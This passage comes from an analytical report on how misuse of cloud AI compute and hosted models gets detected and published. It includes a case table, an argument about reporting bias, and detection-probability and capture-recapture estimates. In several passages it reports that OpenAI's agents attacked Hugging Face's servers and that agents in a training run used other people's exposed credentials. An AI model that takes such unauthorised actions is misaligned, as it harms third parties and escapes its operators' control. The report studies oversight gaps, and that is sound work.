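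| Stolen Azure AI access, 2024 | Hosted model | Microsoft | About five months from discovery to lawsuit | Prompts, images and patterns of use | Microsoft, with a court's help |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Hosted model | Anthropic | Ten days to map the campaign after detecting it | Inference, mixed with other users' work | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Developer's own tests | Hugging Face | Days for the victim, and more than a week for OpenAI | Connections to a site that AI developers often use | Hugging Face on its own systems, then OpenAI |

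The times aren't directly comparable because they start from different events. Microsoft and Anthropic measured from when they noticed the misuse, which could have started some time earlier.

The ability to read content explains better than size or wealth which companies noticed misuse. Microsoft appears in the table twice, with much the same resources and reputation in both cases. It found the stolen keys itself because they led to prompts and images that it could check, but it learned about the surveillance data, which it had promised not to open, from a newspaper.

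The customer's importance may also matter, and these two cases don't distinguish between the explanations. Microsoft had much more to lose by investigating the government customer in one case than the anonymous thieves in the other.

None of these discoveries came from a lender, an insurer or a landlord. This is weak evidence about lenders in particular, because AWS and Microsoft don't depend on loans secured on chips as CoreWeave does, so several of the cases may have involved no such lender. A lender who did find misuse would also probably raise it privately with the borrower. But the cases do show that a lender would have learned little from its usual sources. Shenzhen University paid its bill, the Israeli ministry was a paying customer, and OpenAI had no trouble paying for the servers its agents were using. Hugging Face's attackers took full control of several groups of servers less than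 13 hours after first gaining access, while CoreWeave's May 2026 lenders get an operating report four times a year.

### Misuse that never becomes a case

Companies detect far more misuse than they describe publicly. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but it has described only a small number of operations in detail. It warned that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it had picked the most notable and novel ones. The published cases mostly involve spies and organised criminals, so they don't show who typically misuses Claude.

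The companies also choose when and how to publish. Anthropic's reports show its safeguards working. Microsoft published the stolen-key case while suing the people responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack promptly once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI for information about them.

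A cloud provider has less reason than any of these companies to publish the misuse it finds, and an agreement like CoreWeave's with Meta would restrict what it could tell the press. Counting published cases by who found them is therefore misleading. Suppose cloud providers detect 50 cases of misuse in a year and publish one, while journalists find two and publish both. The public record would show twice as many cases found by journalists as by providers, although providers found 25 times as many. A lack of published cases from cloud providers is therefore not strong evidence that they detect none.

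Misuse that nobody detects is harder still to reason about. None of the five cases involves a customer that rented thousands of chips and used them to develop dangerous AI without safeguards, which is the possibility that worries many supporters of monitoring. Perhaps it hasn't happened. Or perhaps it has, and nobody outside the customer knows. If $N$ such projects had taken place, and each had a chance $d$ of detection and a further chance $r$ of publication once detected, the chance of seeing no published case at all would be

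$$(1 - d \times r)^N$$

With 100 projects and a combined chance of 5%, this is about 0.6%, so an empty record would be good evidence that there had been far fewer than 100. With a combined chance of 0.1%, it is about 90%, and an empty record would mean almost nothing. Providers of bare-metal servers can rarely tell what a model is for, and their contracts discourage publicity, so the true figure is probably much closer to the second than the first. (A project on that scale has many employees, any of whom could talk, so it may not be quite so low.)

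Misuse that initially goes undetected is sometimes found by accident. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI discovered that agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May. OpenAI made this public in August, and might never have discovered it if the July attack had been less serious.

The record of known cases is biased, but a single case is enough to establish some conclusions. A provider can have relevant evidence in its own business records and not recognise it, as Microsoft's two reviews show. A developer can receive a correct warning and let the activity continue, as OpenAI did. A company that hosts a model can find misuse by users who are trying to hide it. But the cases can't provide even a rough range for the share of misuse that goes unchecked.

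Better data could narrow the range. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method would work here if two independent groups each kept a list of the operations they had found:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{n_{12}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $n_{12}$ is the number of operations on both. If AI developers found 50 operations, security firms working for victims found 40, and ten were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200. The two groups together would have found 80 of those and missed 120. The estimate would probably be too low, since an operation that is well hidden from one group tends to be well hidden from the other.

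One such overlap appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes a Russian espionage operation and notes that Microsoft had published its own findings in July on one of the techniques involved. Anthropic already shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies, so a government agency could perhaps assemble the lists. But they would mainly cover misuse of hosted models, because companies that only rent out chips would have very little to list.
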